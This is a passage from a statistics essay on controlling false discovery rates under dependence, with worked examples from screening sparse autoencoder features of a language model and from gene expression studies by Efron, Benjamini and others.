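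The posterior variance describes uncertainty about one dataset. A related result covers repeated datasets with fixed true effects. Mei, Yu and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion*, consider normally distributed statistics under weak dependence, which means that the average size of the correlation between two statistics shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows. At a fixed cut-off, the FDP then converges to the same limit as it would under independence. Its variance doesn't. If a is the expected number of false hits, b the expected number of true ones, V the actual number of false hits and S the actual number of true ones, their formula amounts to

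Var(FDP) ≈ [ b² Var(V) − 2ab Cov(V, S) + a² Var(S) ] / (a + b)⁴.

In the medical-advice screen, a is about 10 and b is about 92, so the first term matters most. With independent features, V has a standard deviation of about 3 and the FDP has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If correlation raises the standard deviation of V to 10, the FDP's standard deviation rises to about 0.09.

Mei and colleagues prove that, in two-sided tests, any non-zero correlation between two null candidates makes their false alarms more likely to coincide, so positive and negative correlations don't cancel each other out. For example, if two null z-scores have a correlation of −0.5, a large positive value of one tends to accompany a large negative value of the other, and both count as hits. Mei and colleagues also find that dependence almost always increases the variance of the FDP, and they recommend reporting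 an estimate of that variance beside the mean. Mei and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests*, extend the result to t-tests, which researchers often use to compare average activations on two sets of prompts.

### When correlation misleads the fitted prior

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the prior and the null distribution. In practice the analyst estimates the prior from the z-scores. This works when there are thousands of independent z-scores, because their spread matches the underlying distribution almost exactly, but it may not work when they are correlated. Even if each null z-score has a standard normal distribution over repeated datasets, the null z-scores in any one dataset can be more spread out or more bunched up than that distribution predicts.

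Efron gives a formula for the size of this effect. Let α stand here for the standard deviation of the correlations between pairs of z-scores, which average zero. The null z-scores in one dataset then behave roughly like draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

σ₀² = 1 + √2 × A,

where A is a random quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation α. A has a single value in each dataset, so it widens or narrows the whole set of nulls together.

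Efron estimated an α of 0.153 for a breast cancer study with 3,226 genes. That is as much correlation as if the genes fell into ten independent groups, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two genes in the same group. If A equals 0.153, σ₀ is 1.10, and more than twice as many nulls as expected have a z-score below −3.

In the medical-advice screen, the same α has a large effect at the cut-off of 3.42. About 10 nulls should pass, but if A is 0.153, about 31 do, and the FDP is around 25 per cent. If A is −0.153, about two pass, and the FDP is around 2 per cent.

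It's unclear whether 0.153 is realistic for SAE features, most of which fire rarely. A researcher can check this without estimating the whole covariance matrix by sampling a few thousand random pairs of features, correlating their firing within each group of prompts, and averaging the squared correlations. With 800 prompts, sampling error adds about 1/800 to this average. Subtracting that and taking the square root gives an estimate of α.

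Efron also simulated the consequences in 1,000 datasets of 3,000 z-scores each. In each dataset, 2,700 z-scores were null and correlated to the same degree as in the breast cancer study, and the other 300 were centred on 2.5. He applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target of 0.10, then recorded the FDP and the width of the central part of the z-score histogram. The FDP averaged 0.091 across all datasets, close to the target, but it averaged 0.03 in the 5% of datasets where the central part was narrowest and 0.29 in the 5% where it was widest.

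The average over all 1,000 datasets meets the target, so the FDR guarantee holds up well here. However, an analyst with one of the widest histograms could have seen from its width that 10 per cent was probably too optimistic. The Bayesian standard is stricter because it concerns the expected FDP given the data, including the width of the histogram. A posterior that ignores the width may therefore be wrong even when the long-run average is right.

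Benjamini thinks that worries about dependence are overstated and that Efron applies them unevenly. Efron had suggested that dependence threatens the original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but not the empirical Bayes approach. Benjamini replies that both approaches rely on the same estimate of the tail-area rate, so dependence can hardly threaten only one of them. At a fixed cut-off, dependence does not change the expected number of false hits divided by the expected number of hits. But this ratio ignores how false hits and total hits are related within one experiment, and an estimate of it may still be sensitive to dependence.

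Benjamini also cites evidence that the procedure is robust. The proof covers some kinds of positive dependence, including the constant correlation that arises when a study compares many groups with one control. Screening for many concepts against a single set of neutral prompts creates similar correlations. A systematic study by Reiner-Benaim found that the FDR stayed at or below the target for two-sided normal tests under a wide range of correlation structures. Benjamini concludes that both approaches are "quite robust" to the dependence in gene studies. He accepts that estimating the null share makes them more sensitive, though "not in a critical way".

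Efron's simulation supports both men. The mean FDP of 0.091 agrees with Benjamini's claim about the FDR, which is an average, and the range from 0.03 to 0.29 shows how far the FDP of a single screen can be from that average. The average can reassure someone who relies on hundreds of screens by different groups, but not someone who plans six months of follow-up work on a single screen.

Benjamini's remark about the null share is harder to accept for methods that fit a whole prior. Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, tested such methods on data with real correlations. From the liver samples of 119 people, they repeatedly drew two random groups of five and compared the activity of 10,000 genes between them. Because the groups were random, there were no true differences, but some of the resulting histograms of z-scores were clearly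 wider than a standard normal curve, and others were narrower.

They then used noise from four of these histograms to simulate datasets in which 60 per cent of true effects were zero. When the noise was too wide, four existing empirical Bayes methods all attributed some of it to real effects and fitted a prior that was too spread out. When the noise was too narrow, the methods fitted a prior that was not spread out enough. Their estimates of the null share were particularly inaccurate. All four methods did reasonably well with independent noise.

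The medical-advice screen shows how this mistake can grow. Suppose again that σ₀ is 1.10 and the true null share is 0.98. About 1,290 features will have z-scores beyond 2 in either direction, compared with about 900 if σ₀ were 1. The previous section used this count to detect a wrong null share. But an analyst who assumes that σ₀ is 1 and chooses the null share to match the count will get 0.93 instead of 0.98. The posterior rule then lowers its cut-off from 3.42 to about 2.98 and reports about 225 features. Half of these are null, though the analyst still estimates the FDP at 10 per cent.

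This example probably overstates the damage a little, because correlation widens the middle of the distribution more than the tails. In one of the liver datasets, the centre of the histogram resembled a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the tails had matched, about 43 of the 10,000 z-scores would have passed a Bonferroni threshold, but none did. Correlation is therefore much less likely to produce a false hit with a z-score of 6 than one with a z-score between 3 and 4, where many of the hits in a screen are likely to be.

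How widely correlation is spread across features matters more than how strong it is. Sun and Stephens use a result by Schwartzman to show that the distortion of the histogram depends on averages of the correlations, and of their powers, over all pairs. If 16,384 features consisted of 8,192 pairs of exact copies, with no correlation between different pairs, the average correlation would be 1/16,383, and the histogram would look almost the same as for independent features. A few factors that influence every feature slightly, such as prompt length or topic, can distort it far more. Removing near-duplicate latents therefore leaves in place the correlations most likely to spoil the fitted prior.

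Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* that an analyst could keep the actual FDP of a dataset below the target, whatever the dependence, if they knew the number of nulls and exactly how the null statistics were spread out in that dataset. They would not need to know which candidates were null. The proof is mostly counting, because the analyst can work out how many nulls lie beyond any cut-off. Dependence therefore causes false hits here by making the nulls in one dataset differ from the distribution that the analyst assumes for them.

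### Counting features or counting concepts

Copies of a feature may do little harm to the fitted prior, but they can still make an FDR misleading. Suppose a screen reports 100 features, of which 90 are near-copies that track one real concept and ten are unrelated false hits. The FDP is 10 per cent if we count features but 91 per cent if we count concepts, because the 90 near-copies then count as one true discovery alongside ten false ones.

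The FDP can also be higher when counted by feature than by concept. If a screen selects ten distinct real features and 90 copies of one false concept, the FDP is 90 per cent by feature and 9 per cent by concept.

The posterior rule can produce the first of these cases by itself. If each of the 90 copies has a 0.01 probability of being null, together they add only 0.9 to the total expected error. At a target of 0.10, a list of 100 hits can have a total expected error of 10, which leaves 9.1 for the other ten features. The rule will therefore accept ten features that each have a 91 per cent chance of being null. If the researcher had merged the 90 copies into one candidate, it would be the only hit.

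Copies loosen the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold in the same way. In a screen of 16,384 features at a target of 10 per cent, the second-smallest p-value has to be below about 0.00001. If 90 copies of a strong feature rank ahead of it, the next p-value only has to be below 0.0006.

Morris and colleagues set their targets for locations, so a wide region counts for more than a narrow one. Those targets do not limit the share of false hits among the 26 peaks flagged in the pancreatic study, or among the 41 regions flagged for an organ effect in the mouse study.

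Duplicating locations doesn't distort the error rate by location if real and null locations are duplicated in the same proportion. Morris and colleagues repeated the pancreatic analysis with only every second location, then every third, and so on up to every eighth. The cut-off and the flagged regions hardly changed, because thinning removed real and null locations in about the same proportion. In SAEs, near-copies are less evenly distributed. Zhang and Wang divided the latents of each SAE into quarters by their average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-copies (latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7) as the average active latent. An FDR by feature therefore gives extra weight to concepts that an SAE represents many times.

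A researcher who wants to make claims about concepts can group the features first and treat each group as one candidate. In the medical-advice screen, a group could count as active on a prompt if any of its features fires. Each group then has its own effect, z-score and posterior probability, and the rule works as before. Morris and colleagues note that their posterior samples can also provide probabilities for the area under a whole peak. Benjamini describes a similar approach in brain imaging, where he and Heller used a pilot study to group voxels into clusters and then tested the clusters in the main experiment. Grouping features by firing patterns doesn't need a pilot study if the researcher ignores the labels when forming the groups.

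It is hard to decide which latents count as copies. Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents by their decoder directions, by when they fire, and by how removing them changes the output, but two latents can match on one measure and differ on another. Researchers should choose the measure that fits the claim they are testing. For example, the latents for "the" and for possessives make sense as two candidates in a screen for association but as one in a screen for steering.

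Even with the right measure, the number of groups depends on how similar latents must be to share a group. Commas, full stops and question marks can count as three concepts or as one, punctuation. A report could give the number of features, the number of groups at a similarity threshold chosen in advance, and the average error rate for each. Someone who plans to steer with every feature needs the error rate by feature, while someone who wants to list the concepts a model represents needs the error rate by group.

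## What happens when the model behind the posterior is wrong?

A researcher who runs the posterior rule with a target of 10 per cent will almost always report a Bayesian FDR just under 10 per cent, even if the model is wrong, because the rule adds candidates until the running average of their estimated error probabilities reaches the target. In the medical-advice screen, the analyst assumed a null share of 0.90 when the true share was 0.98. The reported average was still 10 per cent, but 28 per cent of the hits were null. Drawing more posterior samples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the samples come from the same model.

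An analyst might detect a mistake in the model by checking whether it correctly predicts the number of features with z-scores beyond 2 and the width of the central peak in the z-score histogram. How much harm a mistake does depends mainly on which part of the model is wrong.

### A wrong prior

Molinari and Thoresen warn that two-groups models can be quite sensitive to errors in the null share and in the distribution of real effects. Setting the null share too low fills the list with false hits, as above, while setting it too high mostly reduces the number of discoveries. If the analyst assumes 0.98 and the truth is 0.90, the rule reports about 490 features, only 2.5 per cent of them null. With the correct share, it would report about 670, including some 130 more real ones. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* (2026), which models genetic effects that change over time, likewise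 finds that overestimating the null share makes decisions more conservative. An analyst who is unsure of the null share should therefore err on the high side.

A null share borrowed from earlier studies can also be wrong for the current one. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes online experiments in which a company estimates from its past tests how often a change has a real effect. If that estimate is 20 per cent and the method runs at a level of 0.05, the method limits each hit's estimated probability of being null to 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 per cent. But if only 2 per cent of the current changes have a real effect, a hit that barely meets this limit has a 34 per cent probability of being null.

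The assumed size of the real effects matters less in the medical-advice screen. The model there had real effects with a standard deviation of 3 standard errors. If the true figure is 2, the rule reports about 40 features, and about 14 per cent rather than 10 per cent of them are null.

### A wrong null distribution

Mistakes about the null distribution can do much more harm. The model assumes that the z-scores of null candidates have a standard deviation of 1. This table shows how many of 10,000 null candidates would pass various cut-offs, in either direction, if the true standard deviation were larger.

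| Cut-off | SD 1 | SD 1.10 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 455 | 691 | 1,824 | 4,103 |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 455 | 2,168 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 77 | 996 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 8.6 | 395 |

Correlation between features can give the null z-scores a standard deviation of 1.10 instead of 1. The difference is hard to see in a histogram, but it multiplies the expected number of nulls beyond 5 by nearly ten. In the medical-advice screen, a feature with a z-score of 4 had a 0.10 probability of being null, assuming a null standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 1.10, that probability is about 0.30.

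*Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* points out that a correct null is a much weaker requirement than a correct model of every effect, and compares it to the usual condition for valid p-values. An analyst can't avoid this requirement by giving up posterior probabilities, because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also needs a correct null. Efron writes that every method of simultaneous testing goes wrong if the null distribution is wrong.

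**Dependent tokens.** Suppose a researcher counts each token as a separate observation. If a prompt has m tokens and the firing of a feature at any two of them has correlation ρ, the variance of the feature's average over the prompt is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The true standard error is √5.9 = 2.43 times the one the researcher calculates, so null z-scores have a standard deviation of 2.43, as in the last column of the table. The 40,000 tokens in 800 such prompts carry about as much information as 6,800 independent ones.

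Of the roughly 16,000 null features in the medical-advice screen, more than 2,500 would then pass the cut-off of 3.42, instead of about 10. A Bonferroni correction would raise the cut-off to 4.67, but about 880 would still pass. With correct standard errors and no correction for multiple testing, about 800 would pass at the ordinary 5 per cent level. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) make the general point that a wrong null can do more damage than ignoring the number of tests.

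Efron's example uses a standard formula to compare the pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students on a mathematics test in each of 3,748 California high schools. The central peak of the resulting z-scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the theoretical null gave eight times as many "significant" schools as a null fitted to that peak. Efron suspects that the students within a school were not independent, or that the analysis left out relevant differences between schools.

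Using the prompt as the sampling unit accounts for dependence between tokens in the same prompt, but prompts can be dependent too. If a researcher writes 800 prompts from 40 templates, uses each template in only one group, and the correlation within a template is 0.1, the variance inflation factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Null z-scores then have a standard deviation of 1.7.

**Hidden covariates.** Suppose 60 per cent of prompts with medical advice contain a question, compared with 50 per cent of other prompts. This difference is systematic, unlike the chance imbalances that make z-scores correlated. A feature unrelated to medicine that fires 20 percentage points more often on prompts with a question will fire 2 points more often on the medical prompts. With a standard error of 2.5 points, that shifts its z-score by 0.8.

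If features' responses to questions have a standard deviation of 20 points across features, the z-scores of features unrelated to medicine have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²) = 1.28. Collecting four times as many prompts makes this worse because it halves the standard error, which doubles the typical shift from 0.8 to 1.6 standard errors and raises the standard deviation of the z-scores to 1.89. A minimum effect size of 5 points gives some protection, since a shift of 2 points then counts as null, but it doesn't help with features that respond more strongly to questions.

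In gene studies, Efron names age, race and general health as likely hidden covariates. These covariates widen both the null distribution and the whole histogram. The estimated false discovery rate is still wrong, because the analyst calculates the expected number of false hits from the theoretical null, which is too narrow. Shuffling the labels can't reveal the problem, because it also breaks the link between the covariates and the labels.

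**Activations that are mostly zero.** The usual formulas assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, which may not hold for features that rarely fire. The direction of the error depends on the design. For example, if a study compares average activations in two groups of 400 prompts, a feature that fires on only one prompt has a t-statistic of about 1, however large the activation, because it raises the standard error as much as the average. Such features have test statistics close to zero and almost never become false hits.

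Unequal groups can have the opposite effect. Suppose a null feature fires on 1 per cent of prompts, and the researcher compares 50 prompts that contain a concept with 5,000 that don't. The feature has a 1.4 per cent chance of firing on at least three of the 50. If it fires on exactly three, the z-score is about 3.45 when calculated with one pooled firing rate for both groups. A z-score at least that high should occur only 0.03 per cent of the time, so false alarms are about 50 times too common. Exact tests and permutation tests avoid this error.

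**Filtering before testing.** Benjamini adds that researchers often discard candidates before the statistical analysis starts, which he thinks may be as important a cause as any on Efron's list. He traced the number of genes in three well-known datasets. One study had kept only the most variable genes, another had removed genes whose activity varied less than five-fold between samples, and the breast cancer study had analysed 3,226 of 5,361 genes after filtering on brightness and spot size. He recalls that the audience at a genomics conference almost booed him for saying that such filtering was "not an innocent act".

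Filters that ignore the labels, like the minimum of 12 prompts in the medical-advice screen, are harmless. But suppose a researcher keeps features that fire on at least 5 per cent of the prompts in either group. A null feature with a true rate of 4 per cent passes about a third of the time, mostly when chance has raised its rate in one group. The z-scores of the null features that pass have a standard deviation of about 1.34, and nearly three times as many as expected lie beyond 3.

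### Two gene studies

Efron uses two studies of gene activity to show how much the null distribution can matter. The breast cancer study compared seven patients with a BRCA1 mutation to eight with a BRCA2 mutation. The other study measured 7,680 genes in four men with HIV and four without. He applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each study at a target of 10 per cent, first with the theoretical null and then with an empirical null, a normal distribution fitted to the central peak of the z-scores.

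| Study | Width of the central peak (SD) | Hits, theoretical null | Hits, empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | About 1.5 to 1.6 | 107 | 0 |
| HIV | About 0.75 | 22 | 180 |

In the breast cancer study, the z-scores were so spread out that 107 apparent discoveries looked like ordinary noise. Other statisticians had used the same data to compare methods, assuming that a better method finds more genes. In the HIV study, the z-scores were bunched up, so moderately large values were more surprising than the theoretical null implied.

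Efron traced part of the breast cancer problem to correlated measurements. The samples from the first four BRCA2 patients were strongly correlated with each other, as were those from the last four, so the study had fewer independent observations than the t-test assumed. Treating correlated tokens as independent is the same kind of error. Permuting the patients' labels still produced a null close to the standard normal, so the permutation test did not detect the problem.

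Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, reanalysed both studies with a different method of fitting the null. For breast cancer, they estimated a standard deviation of 1.53, while Efron's method gave 1.62. With their null, a procedure based on local false discovery rates reported no genes until they raised the target to 91 per cent, which supports Efron's conclusion that the data contain little usable signal. For HIV, their estimate was 0.77 and Efron's was 0.74. At a target of 5 per cent, that difference of 0.03 changed the number of hits from 59 to 80. These comparisons show how sensitive the results are to the fitted null, but they can't show which null is right because nobody knows which genes are truly null.

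### Estimating the null from the data

Efron's main method of fitting an empirical null uses the fact that the logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic curve.

1. Smooth the histogram of z-scores and take its logarithm.
2. Near zero, fit a curve of the form a + bz − cz². If the null has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, then c = 1/(2σ₀²) and b = μ₀/σ₀², so b and c give the mean and standard deviation. The height of the curve gives the null share.
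3. Replace each z-score with (z − μ₀)/σ₀ and continue as if the theoretical null were correct.

Under the theoretical null, c is 0.5. In the HIV study, the fitted standard deviation of 0.753 corresponds to a c of 0.88. When Efron applied the theoretical null to those data, the estimated null share was 1.20, but a share cannot exceed 1.

The method depends on what Efron calls the zero assumption, that most z-scores near zero come from nulls. Without some such assumption, the data can't separate nulls from non-nulls, because moving part of the non-null distribution into the null would give the same histogram. Efron also generally assumes that at least 90 per cent of candidates are null.

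Fitting the null also changes the hypothesis being tested. If most features respond slightly to medical advice, their small effects widen the central peak, and the method treats them as part of the null. A hit is then a feature that stands out from most of the others. Efron considers this an advantage. In his example where only effects of at least 1.5 are interesting, the empirical null gave nearly the same answers as the exact posterior probabilities without using the prior, while the theoretical null gave answers that were far off. But an analyst who needs a fixed minimum effect, such as 5 percentage points, can't rely on the fitted null to match that threshold.

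Fitting the null also makes the estimates less precise. In Efron's simulation with 1,500 candidates, it raised the error in the local false discovery rate at a z-score of 3 from 8 per cent to about 25 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from estimating the mean and width of the null. Errors of this kind are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, so for 16,384 independent features the error would be about 8 per cent. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

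Benjamini accepts that theoretical nulls often fail, but doubts this remedy. Hits come from the tails, and the method infers the tails from the centre, which he calls "very precarious". Filtering tends to remove candidates near the centre, which changes how the centre relates to the tails. For example, the 5 per cent filter above makes null z-scores beyond 3 nearly three times as common as the theoretical null predicts, but a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.34 predicts nine times as many. Rarely firing features could cause the opposite error, since a cluster of z-scores near zero may make the fitted null too narrow.

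Benjamini prefers a theoretical null that the analyst has verified, and reports that careful preprocessing solved much of the problem in some datasets. His advice seems especially practical for language models, because an interpretability researcher can usually write new prompts, match their lengths and recompute every statistic, while a geneticist with 15 patients can rarely collect more. A fitted standard deviation of 2.4 is then most useful as a warning to look for the cause.

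### When can the null be learned?

Later theory gives some idea of when an empirical null is reliable. Jin and Cai simulated screens in which 10 per cent of candidates were non-null. As the number of candidates grew from 10,000 to 640,000, the typical error of Efron's estimate of the null standard deviation stayed at about 0.03, because the non-null z-scores kept distorting the peak of the z-score distribution. The typical error of Jin and Cai's own estimate fell from 0.009 to 0.002. Their method averages cos(tz) and sin(tz) over all the z-scores, and at high frequencies t the contribution of the non-nulls tends to cancel out if their effects are spread smoothly.

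Roquain and Verzelen proved that if the number of non-nulls is much larger than n/log(n), where n is the number of candidates, no procedure can both control the FDR and match the power that Benjamini-Hochberg would have with the true null. They assume independent statistics and a normal null with unknown mean and variance, and allow the non-null statistics to have any distribution. For 16,384 features, n/log(n) is about 1,690, or 10 per cent. The theorem concerns orders of magnitude, so this is only a rough guide, but a screen with 2 per cent real effects is in a much better position than one with 20 per cent. They also construct a set of nulls compatible with the data, and an analyst can repeat the screen with each one to see whether the list of hits changes.

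*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) reaches a more positive result under the stronger assumption that every statistic, null or not, contains the same normal noise. The width of the null can then be learned as n grows, as long as fewer than half of the candidates are non-null. The mean can be learned too, unless the non-null fraction is very close to half. The two results are compatible because the shared noise limits how closely non-null candidates can resemble nulls. Features that fire at different rates, with skewed activations, may not satisfy this assumption.

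Recent methods try to avoid assuming that the null distribution is normal. Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, note that hidden covariates often give the null heavier tails than a normal distribution. For each candidate, they split the observations into two halves and estimate the effect in each. The sum of the two estimates contains the effect, while the difference cancels it and leaves only noise. If the errors are symmetric around zero, the sum and the difference have the same distribution for a null candidate, so the differences can serve as a sample of null statistics. The method uses them to control the FDR in finite samples without a formula for the null distribution.

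The method would fix only some of the errors described here. It requires independent observations within each candidate, so correlated tokens still break it. It also requires symmetry, which mostly-zero activations lack. A hidden covariate that shifts both halves equally cancels in the difference but remains in the sum, so it can still produce a false hit. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of mean shifts caused by structured dependence.

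Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction*, model the null as a normal curve multiplied by a polynomial, which allows it to be skewed or have several peaks. Two such curves can be almost the same in the centre and have very different tails, so they rebuild the tail in steps, starting next to the centre and moving outwards. At each step they draw artificial observations from the current estimate and refit the curve. They prove that the FDR stays within the target in the limit of many tests. The proof requires, among other conditions, that non-null candidates nearly vanish from the centre. With normal noise, the share of real effects below any fixed size therefore has to shrink to zero. The medical-advice screen has many weak real effects, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

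Zheng and colleagues conclude from their theory and simulations that estimating the null accurately may matter more for controlling the FDP than modelling the dependence between tests.

### Does more data correct a wrong model?

Chandra and Bhattacharya proved a result about posterior error rates that holds even when the model is wrong. They fix the number of hypotheses and let the number of observations, n, grow. They measure the mismatch between a model and the process that produced the data by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much lower the data's log-probability is under the model than under the true process, on average per observation. Even if no setting of the model's parameters is right, some setting has the smallest divergence.

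For each candidate i that is non-null in the closest setting, let J_i be the extra divergence if the model has to treat that candidate as null. Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior probability that candidate i is null shrinks roughly like exp(−nJ_i). The Bayesian FDR of the list then falls to zero exponentially, at a rate that depends on the candidate that is hardest to distinguish from a null:

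(1/n) × log(Bayesian FDR) → −min J_i.

The theorem covers cut-offs that are set by fixed losses and stay bounded away from 0 and 1. It doesn't imply that the running-average rule makes fewer mistakes as data accumulate, because near-certain hits keep the average low enough for weak candidates to join the list. With 90 certain real effects and a target of 10 per cent, the rule can still add about ten nulls.

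A more serious limitation is that Chandra and Bhattacharya count a decision as correct if it agrees with the closest setting of the model, which may not be the scientific truth. For example, the feature that fires at random has nothing to do with medicine, but it gets a z-score of 3.6 because the medical prompts are longer than the others. If the model has no term for length, its closest setting includes a real difference of about 8 points, so reporting the feature counts as correct and the theorem still holds. With 40,000 prompts in each group instead of 400, the z-score would be about 36, and the posterior probability of a null would be practically zero.

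Treating tokens as independent does less lasting harm, because the false hits it causes would eventually disappear with enough prompts and a fixed number of features. Dependence between tokens makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge to the right values, so the closest setting still gives null features an effect of zero. With only 800 prompts, however, a researcher can still have more than 2,500 false hits.

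The theorem doesn't give a sufficient sample size, because the exponential rate applies only beyond some unspecified sample size and J_i depends on the unknown process that produced the data. J_i can be very small for weak effects. If a real effect is one standard error in size at 800 prompts, J_i is about 1/1,600. The factor exp(−nJ_i) is then 0.61 at 800 prompts, and it takes about 7,400 prompts to bring it below 0.01.

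The theory also assumes a fixed number of hypotheses and an ever larger sample, whereas a typical feature screen has far more candidates than prompts. *High-dimensional Asymptotic Theory of Bayesian Multiple Testing Procedures Under General Dependent Setup* (Chandra and Bhattacharya, 2020) extends the theory to cases where the number of hypotheses grows with the sample size or faster. Its results still describe a limit and use the same definition of truth, so they put no upper bound on the share of false hits in a screen of 16,384 features and 800 prompts.

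## Which methods cope with dependence, and at what cost?

An analyst can either model dependence or choose a rule whose guarantee holds without such a model. The medical-advice screen gives a rough idea of the drawbacks of each choice. If its features were independent, the posterior rule and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would each report about 102 of the 16,384 features at a target of 10 per cent, about 92 of them real.

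### Modelling the shared noise

Sun and Stephens wrote a program, cashr, that estimates how far correlation has distorted the null z-scores in a dataset, together with the prior. In their model, each estimate is a true effect plus its standard error times a noise term. Each noise term has a standard normal distribution over repeated datasets, but the noise terms in any one dataset have the density

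f(z) = φ(z) + w₁φ′(z) + w₂φ″(z)/√2 + w₃φ‴(z)/√6 + …

Here φ is the standard normal density, the primes mark its derivatives, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on vary between datasets. If the noise is independent, every weight is zero. A positive w₂ raises the variance of the nulls to 1 + √2 w₂, which is Efron's formula with w₂ as the random quantity A. The odd-numbered weights shift or skew the histogram. Later weights tend to be small, so cashr uses only the first ten.

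This density has shorter tails than a widened normal curve. In the medical-advice screen, Efron's figure of 0.153 raised the estimated number of nulls beyond 3.42 from about 10 to about 31, assuming that the nulls stayed normal. Using the w₂ term instead gives about 24.

The analysis has three steps.

1. Describe the prior as a spike at zero plus a mixture of normal distributions with different widths, all centred on zero.
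2. Find the mixture proportions and noise weights that best fit all the estimates, with penalties that favour a high null share and small noise weights.
3. Calculate each candidate's posterior from the fitted prior and noise, and apply the running average as usual.

This takes about six seconds for 10,000 candidates. Sun and Stephens tested it on simulated effects with noise from real liver samples, at a target of 10 per cent. The average FDP of Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within the target in every setting, but its FDP in single datasets was often much too high when the noise was wide and much too low when it was narrow. Cashr kept its FDP closer to 10 per cent than any other method they tried, and it found more real effects than most of them.

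They also compared gene activity in two types of leukaemia. Benjamini-Hochberg selected 1,579 of 7,128 genes, cashr 385, and Efron's empirical null 282. When they compared two mouse heart samples with two others, cashr and the empirical null selected no genes, while the same empirical Bayes model without its allowance for correlated noise selected all 17,191. Nobody knows the right answer for these datasets, but it's hard to believe that every gene differed between the heart samples.

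The method uses only the histogram, so it can't use information about which features are correlated. It also assumes correct standard errors. Counting tokens as independent observations gave null z-scores a standard deviation of 2.43, but Sun and Stephens calculate that correlation alone can't widen a normal-shaped histogram beyond a standard deviation of about 1.4. The method would therefore probably misattribute much of the extra width to real effects.

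### Scoring decisions jointly

Even with a full joint posterior, the posterior rule judges each candidate by its own probability. Chandra and Bhattacharya propose a "non-marginal" rule that scores related decisions together. For each candidate i, the analyst names a group of candidates whose effects depend on its effect. A hit then counts as correct only if it is real and every other decision in its group is also right. Write w_i for the posterior probability of this, which depends on the whole list. The rule picks the list that maximises

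the sum of (w_i − β) over the hits,

where β is a cut-off between 0 and 1. If every group has only one member, w_i equals p_i, and the rule reduces to the fixed cut-off that comes from costs.

Suppose two latents, A and B, are near-copies. The posterior probability is 0.50 that only A has an effect, 0.43 that only B does, 0.05 that both do, and 0.02 that neither does. The total probability of an effect is therefore 0.55 for A and 0.48 for B, so a cut-off of 0.40 applied to each latent separately selects both, although the probability that both have an effect is only 0.05. Under the joint rule, the list with both scores 2 × (0.05 − 0.40) = −0.70, A alone scores 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, B alone scores 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03, and an empty list scores zero. The rule therefore selects only A.

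The matching error rate is the average of 1 − w_i over the hits. Since w_i can't exceed p_i, keeping this average below α also keeps the Bayesian FDR below α.

The computation grows quickly with group size, because 20 candidates have about a million possible sets of decisions. Large groups also make hits hard to justify. If a hit has 20 companions, and the decision on each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, w_i is at most 0.36. Chandra and Bhattacharya report better performance than existing Bayesian rules in simulations of a regression over time. They also prove that the rule reaches the right decisions as data accumulate, whatever groups the analyst chooses, though "right" still means agreement with the closest setting of the model. For a screen of thousands of features, the rule seems most practical within small clusters, such as the latents for commas, full stops and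 question marks.

### When Benjamini-Hochberg needs no correction

The original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independence, but the bound on the false discovery rate also holds under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that when a null's p-value is higher, the other p-values tend to be higher too. So when a null has a small p-value by chance, the others tend to be small too, which makes the list of discoveries longer and one false discovery a smaller share of it.

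Fithian and Lei (2020) explain in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* that PRDS holds for one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics if and only if no two of the statistics are negatively correlated. For two-sided tests, any correlation violates it. The medical-advice screen uses two-sided tests, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

Heesen and Janssen (2014), in *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence*, give an example with two null candidates and a target of 1/2. The FDR is 1/2 when the statistics are independent, 7/16 when their correlation is 0.71, and 9/16 when it is −0.71. The last value exceeds the target only slightly, and the liver simulations also suggest that the average FDP usually stays within the target. Fithian and Lei describe a widespread belief that ordinary dependence makes the procedure too cautious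 more often than too lax, which is why many researchers use it without a proof.

Estimating the null share is riskier. Suppose 100 features are copies of one null feature, so their p-values are all equal. At a target of 10 per cent, Benjamini-Hochberg reports all of them if the shared p-value is at most 0.10, so the FDR is 10 per cent. The cautious version of Storey's method counts the p-values above 0.5 and adds one. If the shared p-value is below 0.5, the total is one, the estimated null share is 1/50, and the method reports all 100 copies. This happens half the time, so the FDR is 50 per cent. Heesen and Janssen likewise show that Storey's method can fail under PRDS.

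### Correcting for any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the FDR of the uncorrected procedure is at most α × L × m₀/m under any dependence, where

L = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

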